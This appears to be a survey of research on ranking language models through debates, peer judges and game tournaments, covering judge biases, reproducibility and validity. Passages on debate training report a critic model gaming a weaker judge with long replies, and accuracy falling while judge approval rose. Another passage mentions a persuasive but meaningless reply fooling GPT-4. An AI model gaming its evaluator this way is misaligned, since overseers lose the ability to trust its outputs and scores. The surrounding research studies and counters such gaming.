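If researchers don't assign each model the correct side equally often, win rates partly measure luck. Suppose two equally skilled models debate before a judge who picks the correct answer 80% of the time. A model assigned the correct side in 70% of the debates will win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of them.

Khan and colleagues avoid this by having each debater argue both sides of every question. Let c be the share of debates a model wins with the correct answer, and w the share it wins with the wrong one. Then

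win rate = (c + w) / 2

judge's accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2

If a model argues for the correct answer in half its debates and wins 90% of those, and wins 30% of the debates where it argues for the wrong answer, it wins 60% overall and the judge is right in 80% of the debates. A model with win rates of 70% and 50% also wins 60% overall, but the judge is right in only 60%. With a judge who never made a mistake, every model would win exactly half its debates, so a win rate above 50% means the judge made more mistakes in the model's favour than against it.

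A balanced win rate measures only the persuasive skill that works on a particular judge's weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that this skill went along with more accurate verdicts in their experiment, because better persuaders gained more when they argued for the correct answer. That result may not hold for other models, judges or stories. In the detective debates, effective rhetoric raised the win rate for wrong answers as well as correct ones, so it could win debates without making verdicts more accurate.

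When a model chooses its own side, its win rate also depends on whether it knows the answer. Its beliefs may affect the result even when researchers assign the sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more convincingly for positions that matched their prior beliefs. This helps the judge when those beliefs are true, but it could also make a model's honest mistakes more persuasive.

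Training models to win puts much more pressure on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer, and the critic soon won almost every debate. The solver initially got nearly two-thirds of the problems right. If its accuracy stayed at that level, the judge must have rejected a correct solution in most debates, and the critic's win rate mainly measured how easily long replies fooled the judge.

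Debate training worked better when critiques were limited to 150 words. The solver reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. More importantly, its accuracy held up as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The researchers could see this because they had an answer key. People most want this kind of supervision for questions that have no answer key, and there a model learning to find the truth could look much the same as one learning to fool the judge.

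## Ranking models by how they argue and how their peers judge them

Some researchers rank models by having them debate each other, with other models as judges. These rankings need no answer key or human voters, so researchers can repeat them cheaply whenever a new model comes out. But a debater's win rate depends partly on its judge's weaknesses, and in some of these rankings the judges are also contestants.

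### Auto-Arena, step by step

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole process. First, a model acting as examiner writes questions in eight categories, such as mathematics, coding and role-play. The examiner also competes, but its prompt doesn't mention this.

Two models then argue over each question for three rounds. In the first round, model A answers, model B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, and A answers that too. They swap roles in the second round, and in the third each criticises and questions the other. One question was how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "LETTER" (720/4 = 180, because E and T each appear twice). Yi-34B miscounted the repeated letters and miscalculated the factorials. Claude 3 Haiku pointed out both errors and asked about "BANANA", and Yi-34B got the factorials wrong again.

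Next, a committee of five models reads the whole exchange. These are the highest-ranked models at that point, excluding the contestants and any model from the same family as either. Models are ranked by MMLU score until there are results from these contests. Each judge gives a verdict, reads the other verdicts and may revise its own, and the majority decides.

Finally, the software fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. The main experiment saved money by matching each of its nine models against only about four opponents of similar rank, with 40 questions per pair. The tournament cost about $45.

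### What each stage adds

Zhao and colleagues compared their ranking with the one from human votes on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. For nine models, this is 1 − Σd²/120, so each published correlation gives the total disagreement:

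| Version of Auto-Arena | Correlation with human votes | Σd² |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.67% | 10 |
| Without discussion among the judges | 88.33% | 14 |
| Judges see only the first answers, with no debate | 86.67% | 16 |

If one model moves two places and the two models it passes each move one, Σd² can change by 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The debates therefore improved the ranking no more than placing one model two places better could. This is weak evidence that arguing reveals differences that the first answers don't.

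Auto-Arena's advantage over older benchmarks is also uncertain. The best of them, Arena-Hard, had a correlation of 85.71%. With nine untied models, no whole-number sum of squared rank differences gives that figure, but with seven models a sum of 8 does, so the two benchmarks were probably compared on different sets of models. After Zhao and colleagues added six newer models, Auto-Arena's correlation was 92.14% and Arena-Hard's was only 45.36%. Correlations over so few models can change a lot when the set of models changes.

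Discussion raised the rate at which two judges agreed from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% for human annotators on another benchmark. Some of this increase may be conformity, since the judges had read one another's verdicts.

A model doesn't seem to gain much from debating questions it wrote itself. GPT-4 Turbo won 80% of its debates with Claude 3 Haiku on its own mathematics questions and 77% on Haiku's. However, these two models were far apart in ability, and a small advantage could matter more between closely matched models.

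### Debating judges and debating contestants

In *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the judges debate while the models being judged only answer questions. The judges were copies of one model with different assigned roles, and they discussed which of two answers was better. On 80 questions, discussion raised agreement with the human majority from 53.8% to 60.0% for GPT-3.5 (five more questions) and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4 (two more). An earlier method, in which a single model explained and scored the answers several times in both orders, came within one question of the discussion's result for each model. When all the judges had the same role, discussion gave no real improvement over a single judge.

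In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) ranked nine models by having them debate 25 open-ended topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Each pair debated every topic twice, swapping sides, and a model had to win both debates to win the topic. Their ranking differed from Chatbot Arena's in the order of only 3 of the 36 pairs of models.

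GPT-4 was both the judge and a contestant. It won 167 topics, drew 32 and lost one. Moniri and colleagues argue that the symmetric design stops the judge from biasing the contest, but swapping sides doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own arguments. As a check, they had Llama 3 70B judge the debates of one contestant, Llama 2 13B. GPT-4 still beat Llama 2 13B by 21 topics to 0, so favouritism probably wasn't the main reason for GPT-4's success. But Llama 2 13B went from losing 0–5 against Mixtral to winning 8–4, so the choice of judge can decide closer contests.

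GPT-4 most often cited clarity and coherence as reasons for its verdicts. Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that a weak judge may reward models for seeming factual, and add that human voters can do the same.

### Position, length and family

Judges can prefer an answer because of where it appears. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 model judges each pair of answers in both orders. If order made no difference, the first answer would win half the time. Its share of wins was within 0.4 percentage points of half for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 points away for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B was also among the most consistent judges, giving almost identical verdicts when asked again, so consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is fair.

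A judge's position bias can also change direction. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it favoured the second in 273 of the 329 comparisons where order affected its verdict. Researchers therefore can't correct for position by subtracting a fixed amount for each judge.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge both orders and average the verdicts. This cancels a simple preference for one position, but it requires twice as many judgments. It can also discard information, because the result is a tie whenever the judge picks a different answer in each order, even if one answer was better.

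Judges' preference for long answers seems to have weakened. The correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. However, they used only one prompt, and the correlation doesn't control for answer quality. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) still found a length bias in three of its four judges. Benchmark designers can limit the length of answers, as Auto-Arena does, or adjust win rates for differences in length.

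Preference for a judge's own family is harder to measure because a good model's relatives may favour its answers simply for being good. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two by comparing how different judges treated the same answers. They used four families of older open-weight models, and no judge assessed its own answers:

| Family of the answers | Share of wins with a judge from the same family | Share with judges from other families |
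|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

On average, a judge from the same family raised a model's win rate by 6.7 percentage points. In the table, Qwen and Yi both have a bias of 7.6 points. A simpler method, comparing how often each judge picked its own family's answers and other families' answers, would give Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

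Judges may prefer text from their own family partly because it is familiar. They found such text more predictable, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. The size of the preference varies between studies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did, although that average includes judges ranking their own answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in its data.

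Researchers can exclude judges related to a contestant or give every model family equal weight on the panel. In Awuni and colleagues' data, replacing a balanced panel with one of a different make-up changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

### When the contestants are also the judges

Family preference can give a company an advantage simply for having more models in the pool. Suppose company X has four models and company Y has two, all equally good, and every judge picks its own family's answer 60% of the time. When an X model meets a Y model, the remaining judges are three from X and one from Y. The X model's expected share of the votes is

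(3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.55

If each vote counts as a result, this gives X models a lead of about 35 Elo points even though they are no better. Auto-Arena's rule against related judges would prevent this, but it would leave this pool with no judges. The rule works only when the pool includes several model families.

Excluding related models from the judging committee doesn't remove a preference that different model families share. If Auto-Arena's top five models all favor a certain style of answer, models that write in that style will win more often, rise in the ranking and join later committees. Agreement among the judges could then increase without their verdicts becoming more accurate.

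Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, tried to reduce such biases by combining rankings from all the contestants. Three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models answered each question, then each model ranked all six anonymous answers, including its own. The researchers used several voting rules to combine the six rankings and preferred Kemeny–Young, which picks the order that conflicts with the fewest of the judges' pairwise preferences.

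For example, suppose three judges rank answers as A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. The order A, B, C reverses one of the second judge's pairwise preferences and one of the third's, for a total of two. Every other order reverses at least three, so A, B, C wins.

On a general set of questions, the combined ranking had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking, compared with 0.31 for the best single judge. Both figures are low partly because the human ranking reflects overall preference, and the best model doesn't give the best answer to every question. When Gao and colleagues averaged the combined rankings over each test set, the correlation was above 0.9 on four of the five sets in their main comparison.

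The combination also reduced self-preference. On the general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average place of 3.0 (lower is better), while the other models gave it 3.9. Removing each model's vote for itself moved Haiku's combined place by only 0.04. But on the mathematics questions, removing those votes reversed the top two models. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with self-votes included (2.25 against 2.37), but Sonnet was ahead without them (2.33 against 2.51). Even without self-votes, two of each model's five judges are related models.

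### Estimating human ratings with one judge

*JudgeArena* estimates the ratings that human voters would give, using a single judge that need not be a contestant. By default, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the software turns the difference in scores into a win probability:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of A − score of B)))

A one-point lead gives A a 57% chance and a nine-point lead gives it 94%, so narrow verdicts affect the ratings less than clear ones.

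The researchers tested this with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, using 2,000 pairs of LMArena answers from 20 models. The resulting ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 Elo points per model. Errors of this size can easily reverse the order of closely rated models, though some of the error is probably sampling noise, since the test used only about 100 comparisons per model.

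Single verdicts are much less reliable than the ratings. Cohen's kappa between Gemma and the human voters was 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers relabelled 200 questions in English and French themselves, they did only slightly better, with 0.2. People disagree a lot about which answer is better, so a judge may be useful for averages even when its individual verdicts are poor.

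### Measuring the discussion itself

Other researchers use debates to study how models interact. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of the small model Llama 3.2 3B discuss 362 topics from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their views. One copy played an evidence-driven analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist. Their final positions had an average similarity of 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, which Reza interprets as a natural tendency to seek consensus.

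The measure is cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts' meaning. Two texts on the same topic can score high even when they reach opposite conclusions, so the 0.88 is hard to interpret without a score for debaters who never exchanged messages. The assigned roles also didn't put the debaters on opposite sides, so many pairs may have agreed from the start. The range of arguments narrowed during the discussions, which is better evidence of convergence. Two copies of another model converged less when Reza told them to be contrarian, but this changed both the model and the instructions.

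Agreement may also be a poor sign of a good discussion. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, compared measures of the outcome with four measures of the process:

- Engagement is how much agents change their positions, weighted by the quality of their reasoning.
- Responsiveness is how often an agent moves towards the others' earlier positions.
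- Balance is higher when disagreement shrinks gradually, without a sudden collapse or repeated reversals.
- Influence asymmetry is 0 when all agents influence one another equally and 1 when one agent has all the influence.

If an agent moves from −1 to +1 on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, with reasoning rated 0.8, the move adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the total used to calculate average engagement.

The researchers showed people pairs of debates about city planning or politics and asked which was the better discussion. They also compared the measures with correctness on 100 exam questions. These are the results for debates between GPT-4o agents:

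| Measure | Matches human choice, city planning | Matches human choice, politics | Correlation with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether agents reached consensus | 57% | 55% | 0.19 |
| Model judge's score | 63% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Agents' satisfaction with the outcome | 66% | 62% | 0.44 |
| Average of the process measures | 75% | 74% | 0.56 |

Consensus was barely better than chance at predicting which debate people preferred. The process measures did best, but the comparison favours them because people were asked to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, which are largely what these measures are designed to capture. Each percentage also comes from at most 60 pairs, so its margin of error is at least 11 points.

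The correlation with correct answers avoids that problem. When most agents were wrong at first, debates with high process scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. However, the process scores depend on a model judge's ratings of the reasoning, and the judge may give higher ratings to reasoning that leads to the right answer. The scores are therefore still subject to the biases of model judges, and part of their correlation with correct answers may come from the judge's own knowledge of the subject.

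### Does agreement with human votes validate a debate test?

A cheap substitute for human voting should be judged by how well it agrees with human votes, but the test should use models of similar strength. Auto-Arena's first nine models ranged from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo, and most sensible tests would rank those two correctly. On JudgeArena's 20 more closely matched models, the correlation between Gemma's ranking and the human ranking was 0.72 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.91).

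Agreement with human rankings is much weaker evidence that a test measures skill at arguing, because general ability could produce the same order. In Gao and colleagues' data, plain accuracy on MMLU, which involves no debate or judges, correlated at 0.93 with the ranking from human votes, while peer judgement of the same questions correlated at 0.92. A debate ranking that matched the human votes perfectly would add no information about the models beyond what the votes provide.

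Human preference can also differ from correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges at matching human preferences but 20th at picking objectively correct answers. A high correlation among ordinary models also doesn't protect a benchmark from a model designed to exploit its judge. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of model judges, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 gave high rankings to a meaningless reply written to persuade.

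The most informative cases would be pairs of models whose order in the debate rankings differs from their order in the voters' rankings. Researchers could give both models in each pair a task with a known answer, such as finding errors planted in an argument. If the model ranked higher in the debates usually did better, that would be good evidence that the debates measure a skill the votes miss. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Moniri and colleagues report such a test.

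## What the nine cases share: reproducibility, fairness and what outcomes measure

A high place in a debate ranking can come from skill at arguing, from general ability or from the judges' tastes. The other cases leave a similar gap between what happened in the contest and what researchers conclude from it:

| Case | Who plays | What decides the outcome | Invalid replies | Claim | Main threat to the claim |
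|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clembench and MindGames | Copies of one model; rival teams' agents | Game rules | Clembench ends the episode; MindGames has a rule for each game | Skill at dialogue and strategy | Other players' errors count as wins |
| Repeated games and bargaining | Copies, other models, scripts or people | Choices and payoffs | Some studies ask again, others exclude the reply or substitute a choice | A tendency to cooperate or share | Wording, partners and memory of famous games |
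| Corrected four-game benchmark | Seven models against one another | Payoffs | The software entered a fixed move and didn't mark it | Reasoning about other players | The software's moves counted as the models' |
| Game Arena chess and poker | Pairs of frontier models | Game rules; chips won | A loss in chess, a check or fold in poker | Planning and managing risk | Few games between close models; profits from weak opponents |
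| Ten-game leaderboard | 39 models | Wins, draws and losses | Episodes from sessions flagged as faulty don't count | One overall strength | One number for unlike games |
| Werewolf | Eight models in two teams | Which team wins | The player forfeits the turn | Skill at deceiving and at detecting deceit | Luck with roles and teammates |
| Multi-agent debate | Usually copies of one model | A known answer | No illegal moves, but the answer must be readable | Discussion improves accuracy | Extra computation and weak baselines |
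| Debate before a judge | Two models with opposite answers | A judge's verdict | No illegal moves; some studies check quotations | The true side has an advantage | The judge's weaknesses |
| Rankings by argument | Models that debate and judge | Mostly other models' votes | No illegal moves; some designs limit length | Overall quality or skill at arguing | The judges' preferences |

### Rerunning the code, repeating the design, reaching the same conclusion

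People use "reproducible" to mean different things. It can mean that rerunning the analysis on the saved records gives the same numbers, that the games can be played again under the same design to produce new records, or that another team testing the same claim in its own way reaches the same conclusion.

Rerunning the code is the easiest of these checks, but it catches the fewest mistakes. The four-game benchmark would have passed this check despite its faulty parser.

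In the collective-risk study, six players pay into a shared pool over ten rounds, and repeated games often differed even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random a model's word choice is, and at zero a model should always pick the most probable word. Huynh and colleagues found an average of 5.5 distinct records in every ten games at temperature zero, compared with 6.6 at their usual setting of 0.7. Two games had the same record only if each player's choices matched in all ten rounds, so one different payment out of 60 was enough to make a new record. The service that ran the models accepted a random seed but didn't guarantee identical text.

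The averages were much more stable than the individual games. At temperature zero, each model's mean payment, out of a possible 40 units, was within 0.3 units of its usual level. Replaying the study therefore gives a new sample of the same behaviour, which is enough to check a claim about averages but not a particular game.

Fixing the random seed where the software allows it can also preserve an unlucky set of draws. When a group missed its target, everyone lost their money if a random draw fell below the risk level, and the study used the same ten draws throughout. All ten were below 0.47, so every group that missed at a risk of 0.5 or more lost everything. In the main self-play games, 96 of the 143 groups that missed lost everything, compared with about 69 expected from their risk levels. Anyone who reused the seeds would find the same excess. Huynh and colleagues avoided the problem by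 scoring each group's expected payoff, and the players never saw the draws.

Repeating a study can also show which findings to drop. Grok 4.20 paid more as the risk rose, and did so again at temperature zero. The pattern disappeared in a later rerun and under one rewording of the prompt, so the researchers don't treat it as a stable response.

Independent tests of a claim are rarer. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated the six-party negotiation benchmark with a wider range of models and reproduced the adversarial behaviour. But it found some of the original comparisons unfair, because models did well on some measures and badly on others, and because the results were sensitive to the configuration. It also found too little variety in the games.

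Game Arena's results allow a partial check of its chess ranking. Five of the eleven models in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' chess tournament also appear on the later ten-game leaderboard, where they faced mostly different opponents. Their order at chess was the same both times: Gemini 3 Flash, o3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gaps between them changed, however. For example, GPT-5 mini's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 grew from 336 points to 542.

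### Retired models and new software

The other six models from that tournament, including the winner, Gemini 3 Pro, aren't on the later leaderboard. Game Arena has since retired three of the five that are. According to Plomecka and colleagues, it stopped scheduling matches for six models in early October 2026 as newer ones arrived. As a result, 293 of the 6,972 possible matchups, each a pair of models in a particular game, were never played. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, never played o3, so the leaderboard estimates their relative strength from their results against common opponents.

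This works as long as enough common opponents remain. If two groups of models had no connection through shared opponents, their results alone couldn't place them on one scale. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list this turnover as an open problem for comparisons over time.

Changes to the harness software changed the ranking more than new opponents did. Game Arena enters a model as a new competitor when its harness changes, so the two effects can be compared. Between the leaderboard's first release and November 2026, 16 new models joined. Among the 15 older models whose harness stayed the same, 2 of 105 pairs swapped places, and no model moved more than one place. When the comparison includes the eight models that re-entered with the updated harness, 34 of 253 pairs swapped places, and the largest move was eight places.

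A score without a harness version is hard to interpret, even if the exact model is named. Researchers who update the harness could keep some models on the old version for a while, so that readers can tell whether a higher score comes from the harness or the model.

Public transcripts help with some of these problems. Outsiders can use them to apply a different parser, mark the moves that the software supplied, and check whether the ranking changes without the affected games. But transcripts can't show what a model that gave no answer would have played, or how its opponents would have responded. If the software entered a defection by default in round 3 and the opponent retaliated in round 4, deleting the defection doesn't show how round 4 would have gone without it. The only remedy is to replay the game, which may be impossible once the model is no longer available.

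### Equal seats and unequal budgets

Most contests try to balance who moves first, but a study can be balanced overall without being balanced within each comparison. When Huynh and colleagues put two models at one table, each model had a block of adjacent seats and kept it for all ten games of a condition. Only across the full set of conditions did every model hold every seat equally often. A surprising result in one condition could therefore come from the seating.

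Game Arena plays mirrored episodes, in which two models swap positions under the same random seed. If only one half of a mirrored pair has been played, the scheduler keeps the other half available even when the ranking of the two models already seems clear. Mirroring makes the ratings more precise in games with a lot of luck. When Plomecka and colleagues took the pairing into account, the uncertainty intervals became about 12% narrower in bargaining and 10% in poker.

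Equal resources are harder to define. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran every model with its provider's default settings and length limits. This treats the companies alike and tests roughly what a customer would get, but it lets some models reason far longer than others. On the later leaderboard, tokens per chess turn ranged from 1,531 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 29,989 for Grok 4.7. More tokens didn't guarantee better play, since Opus had the higher chess rating (976 against 844).

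Equal token budgets wouldn't mean equal costs either. GPT-6 Astra used 6,684 tokens per chess turn, costing about 31 cents, while Gemini 4 Carbon used 16,255, costing about 16 cents. Gemini would therefore reach a token limit sooner than GPT-6 Astra but a spending limit later.

Plomecka and colleagues report ratings and costs together instead of imposing a common budget. For each game, they divide a model's cost per turn by the average cost in that game. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios and convert it to cents. Six models have the highest rating available at their cost or less:

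| Model | Combined rating | Adjusted cost per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 27.74¢ |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 7.24¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 2.40¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 210.6 | 1.04¢ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 119.2 | 0.23¢ |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.8 | 0.13¢ |

GPT-6 Luna ranks last of 39 on the combined rating but belongs on this list because no cheaper model is stronger. The table is more useful than the ranking for choosing a model, though it doesn't show which model uses computation most efficiently, because companies set their own prices.

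Prompts and added software raise a similar question. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on an agent benchmark. If a team has optimised a separate agent around each model, the scores compare complete systems, and the difference might disappear or reverse if both models used the same software. MindGames compared complete systems, because teams wrote their own prompts and tools. Game Arena comes closer to comparing the models themselves.

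Even when all models use the same software, it can still suit some better than others. When eight models re-entered the ten-game leaderboard with the updated harness, the five Claude models gained 54 to 101 points, the two Gemini models gained 40 and 57, and Grok 4.3 gained 21. Claude models held the bottom three places in the first release, and at least part of their poor performance seems to have come from the harness.

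### Organisers who rank their own products

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, which Google owns, run Game Arena, and Google's models lead most of its rankings. Gemini models came first in the chess and Werewolf tournaments and hold the top two places on the ten-game leaderboard, but GPT-5.2 won the poker tournament, where Gemini 3 Pro lost money.

As safeguards, the organisers publish the harness and the full game records, so outsiders can inspect the prompts and recalculate the results. Models play through public interfaces under the same rules, and the outcome of a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The harness update also helped the returning Claude models more, on average, than the returning Gemini models.

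Even with public code, readers can't tell whether a different selection of games, which the organisers choose, would have produced a different leader. Plomecka and colleagues tested this by removing each game in turn, and the same four models stayed in the top four every time. No single game therefore determined which models were in the top four, but this is a weaker test of the selection as a whole, because half of the ten games are open board games and nine games always remain.

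A tournament designed and run by an independent group would be better evidence. Cost is an obstacle, but the group could start with one or two games and a few top models.

### Ability, disposition, opponents and setting

A model that gets good deals in a bargaining game may bargain well. It may also push hard because the prompt describes a ruthless trader, its opponents may give in too easily, or the rules may favour whoever makes the last offer. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a single score, but they can test them by changing the prompt's wording, the opponents and the rules one at a time.

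The collective-risk study shows how much a model's apparent disposition can depend on the prompt's wording. The original prompt contained two hints at an equal split of 20 units each. When Huynh and colleagues removed the hints, Qwen3-235B's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. Its groups, which had almost always missed the target, now reached it but overpaid so much that they earned less. Grok 4.20 overpaid under most wordings, but one rewording that kept every rule and both hints cut its average from 35.1 to 20.6 units. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid about 20 units under both changes, so calling it an equal splitter is much safer than calling Qwen stingy or Grok generous.

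The choice of outcome also affects how models compare. Groups of Gemini and groups of Grok both reached the target in every self-play game, but a Gemini player ended with an expected 20.0 units on average, and a Grok player with 5.0.

The size of the population can also change which model comes out best. Huynh and colleagues used the same recorded payoffs to calculate which models would spread in populations of six and 30 agents if agents tended to copy others that earned more. The six agents all played at one table, where players succeed or fail together, so a player who pays less never has a lower expected payoff than a tablemate who pays more. Copying therefore favoured Qwen, which tended to pay less than its tablemates. At a risk of 0.9, the resulting mix of models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. With 30 agents mixing across tables, copying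 favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

### A simulated market that produced its own result

Researchers sometimes attribute behaviour to the agents or to a policy when the setting caused it. Zhu and Chang (2026) found this in their own simulation of hotel sales, reported in *When Guardrails Look Effective*. One copy of a model played the buyer and another the seller. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of open-weight models, and 30 buyer profiles with different tastes and budgets.

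The study tested two rules together. One stopped the seller from asking about private matters such as the buyer's budget. The other stopped the seller from forcing extras such as breakfast into the basic package. The measure of success was welfare, the combined gain of buyer and seller:

buyer's gain = V − p − o

seller's gain = p − C

welfare = V − C − o

V is what the purchase is worth to the buyer, p is the price, C is the seller's cost and o is the value of the buyer's best alternative. If V is 200, C is 80 and o is 20, a price of 150 gives the buyer 30 and the seller 70. A price of 120 gives the buyer 60 and the seller 40. Total welfare is 100 either way, so a rule that only lowers prices helps buyers without creating welfare.

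In the first version, the rules seemed to raise welfare at every model size. But that version had also given the two groups of sellers different formats. Without the rules, the seller offered one bundle and the buyer had to take it or leave it. With them, the seller listed extras separately and the software picked the best combination for the buyer. Zhu and Chang then used the second format for everyone:

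| Model size | Welfare change, different formats | Welfare change, same format (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 (−8.1 to 23.8) |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 (−26.2 to −5.2) |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 (−1.5 to 56.6) |

Most of the apparent benefit for the smallest model had therefore come from the format, and for the middle-sized model the effect changed sign. Each figure in the last column still comes from only one conversation per buyer and condition. When Zhu and Chang repeated the conversations three times for the four buyers with the largest gains at 14 billion parameters, the average gain fell from 229 to 37.6. Some fall was likely because they had picked the most extreme results. But random variation between conversations accounted for half of the total variation in this test, even at a low temperature of 0.2.

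In a check of whether the "self-interested" seller was pursuing profit, a prompt that put more pressure on it to make money led to more probing questions but lower profit, 33.8 compared with 57.5 under the standard prompt. The check used only three buyer profiles with two conversations each, so it doesn't prove that the seller ignored its incentive, but it does mean that calling the seller self-interested requires better evidence than the wording of its prompt.

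In tests with scripted sellers, the two rules lowered welfare by 24.5 when the program always maximised profit, because it was already selling the most efficient packages. They raised welfare by 18.7 when the program forced unwanted extras on buyers. Buyers gained 44.0 in both cases. Whether the rules help overall therefore depends on the kind of seller, which the language-model experiment hadn't established.

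Zhu and Chang classify the original estimate as invalid and the corrected one as inconclusive, which seems right. They don't conclude that such rules fail. They also recommend keeping full records, including prompts and hidden information. If two sales end with the same package at the same price, but only one seller exploited the buyer's budget, no statistic based on packages and prices can distinguish the two sales.

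### Estimating an ability from many scores

Another way to improve construct validity is to combine many imperfect tests. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few hidden traits that explain why people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that this works poorly when applied directly to language models. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so the main "ability" the analysis finds is often a proxy for model size.

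Researchers who predict scores from model size, by contrast, ignore measurement error, so they can mistake the quirks of particular tests for abilities. Kearns combines the two approaches in a statistical model where size affects abilities, abilities affect scores, and each score contains error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, it predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the size-based method. It also fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, on measures that penalise complexity.

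The same confusion could easily arise with games. If larger models win more often at both poker and bargaining, the two rankings will agree even if the games share no particular social skill. Kearns studied question lists, though, and contests would be harder to analyse this way because companies usually don't publish the size of their best models and a win rate also depends on the opponents.

### Do the scores predict anything outside the test?

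There is little evidence that game or debate scores predict how models behave in deployed systems with several agents. None of the nine cases tests this directly. Some debate rankings agree with human votes, but the voters compared answers to prompts, which doesn't show how agents work together.

Game Arena's chess ranking predicts very little about how the same models do at poker, so it probably predicts little about how they would do at purchasing or staff scheduling.

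Patel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about industrial agents in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, arguing that rankings from average scores don't carry over to unfamiliar settings. The paper draws on fourteen studies built around one benchmark and on seven earlier benchmarks, and cites competitions whose rankings changed between the public test and a hidden one. Patel proposes measuring predictive validity, the correlation between ranks inside and outside the test. If four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a game and 2, 1, 4 and 3 in later use, the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15) = 0.6.

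Deployed systems also have problems that tests of single agents can miss. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a system made up of safe agents may still be unsafe. Agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, and agents can reinforce one another's errors. They recommend testing in stages, from simulation to gradually wider use, and comparing several kinds of evidence throughout.

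Staged testing would be a good opportunity to check whether game scores predict how models perform in real work. Reid and colleagues describe a company where a personnel agent handling new hires has to coordinate with agents for computer access and payroll. Researchers could rank several models on a coordination game, record a prediction about which would cause the most missed or duplicated steps, and then run each in a limited trial. Even a modest correlation between game rankings and trial results would be more informative than more precise game ratings.

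### Checks and the failures they would catch

Most of the following checks cost much less than a full tournament. Scripted players are especially cheap and can expose a fault before researchers pay for any games.

| Check | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Run the whole pipeline with a player that returns only blank replies | Parser defaults that look like honesty, ruthlessness or skill, as in the four-game benchmark |
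| Count errors separately for each player and its opponents | Ratings that rise because other players break the rules, as in Secret Mafia |
| Include scripted players with known behaviour | A policy effect that depends on an untested assumption about the agents, as in the hotel market |
| Strengthen the stated goal and see whether behaviour follows | A "self-interested" agent that doesn't reliably pursue its interest |
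| Keep formats, limits and decision rules the same across conditions | A benefit that comes from the software, like most of the 87.4-point welfare gain |
| Repeat each condition and reword the prompt | A disposition that belongs to one wording, such as GPT-4o-mini's low rate of bluffing in the four-game benchmark |
| Test each model with copies, with fixed partners and in mixed groups | Success that depends on familiar partners, as when one Qwen player made Gemini's groups fail |
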